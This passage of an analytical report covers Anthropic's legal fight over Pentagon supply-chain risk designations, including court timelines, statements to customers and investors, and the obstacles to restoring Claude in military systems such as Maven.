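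Anthropic's case also concerns what the military buys during a war, and judges are more reluctant to interfere with that than with grants or dismissals. Some judges who dislike Katsas's definition may prefer to wait for a case in which the Pentagon applies it to a company with less influence over a wartime system. Morse is right that Anthropic's chances are far better than those of an ordinary petition, but they seem about even rather than "likely".

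A grant could still be months away. In the CFPB case, the full court agreed to a rehearing about four months after the panel's ruling and scheduled the argument for 24 February 2026, 193 days after the ruling. At the same pace, it would hear Anthropic's case in early April 2027. The lack of a decision in the first two months is therefore weak evidence of what the judges think.

### What Anthropic told customers, judges and investors

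Anthropic has described the damage from the dispute differently to customers and to the courts. On 5 March Amodei told customers that the designation plainly applied only where they used Claude "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts. In court, the company presented evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless called the risk to Anthropic "relatively contained" in April.

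The two descriptions are compatible, because a small share of customers can account for a lot of money. But Amodei based his assurance on Section 3252, which he called narrow. Lin has since canceled the designation under that law, and the remaining one covers more of contractors' work. A contractor that relied only on Amodei's March statement could now break the rules.

Anthropic also had to explain the dispute to investors because it plans to sell shares to the public. By 3 October, it had warned in a prospectus that the government's attitude toward it could hurt its relations with customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before such a sale, is dated 26 October. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's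 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing lists the Pentagon as a risk, along with Amodei's reputation and the possibility that AI could endanger humanity.

Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so they may warn of harm they do not expect. Deccan Chronicle noted that warnings about government policy are routine, particularly for contractors. But some of the harm to Anthropic had already occurred. One partner had stopped using Claude in its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although neither designation covered that work. Customers may avoid a company because they expect the government to cause trouble for it, even when no rule requires them to.

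Anthropic also had problems in Washington beyond its dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that in June the government ordered the company to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to the capital over a weekend to argue against an export control, apparently the same measure. Customers with no connection to the US military could therefore lose a model because of a government decision.

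The government also appeared to still want something from Anthropic. The National Security Agency kept its permission to use the company's products into August.

### What a return to the Pentagon would require

The Section 4713 designation is the main legal bar. The full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court could cancel it, or a defense secretary could withdraw it without waiting for a court. Hegseth seems unlikely to withdraw it. He called his decision final in February and said in June that "every passing day" proved it right.

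The California case can't remove that bar because Lin's August judgment canceled only the older designation, under Section 3252. She had declined in April to halt the suit while the government appealed her injunction, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*. If the Ninth Circuit reversed the August judgment, Anthropic could again face the Section 3252 designation and Trump's order to civilian agencies. While the judgment stands, civilian agencies such as the Treasury can buy Claude again without waiting for the D.C. Circuit.

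If Anthropic won in the D.C. Circuit, the judges would cancel its exclusion and restore its right to compete for Pentagon work, but they would not order the department to sign a contract. The Pentagon could still choose its present suppliers, as long as it did not do so to punish Anthropic for its speech.

The Pentagon's own orders would also remain in effect. Davies did not call Anthropic a supply-chain risk in her April removal memorandum, so the memorandum would not automatically lapse with the designation. She or a successor would have to withdraw it or grant an exemption. Hegseth's January memorandum, which requires the "any lawful use" term in AI contracts, would still apply to a new agreement.

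Anthropic and the Pentagon would then return to the dispute that began in September 2025. They might settle the part about surveillance by starting from the clause on purchased data in OpenAI's contract. Autonomous weapons would be harder to settle, because OpenAI accepted a weaker limit than the one Anthropic wants.

A newer rule might make an agreement easier. In June, according to Constantin, a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. Anthropic could accept this without giving up much, since it already has no way to reach a model running on the Pentagon's systems. The rule also addresses the sabotage Michael said he feared, and it applies to every supplier.

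Even if Anthropic had a contract, engineers would have to undo the work of the phaseout before Maven could use Claude again. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

In the same announcement, quoted by Fortune, the department promised it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". That policy is a good argument for making Claude available in Maven as one of several models, but not for restoring it as the main one.

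Contractors might return to Claude before the military did. If the designation ended and Davies' order no longer applied to contractors, a software company could use Claude to write code for an Army program even if the Pentagon bought nothing from Anthropic.
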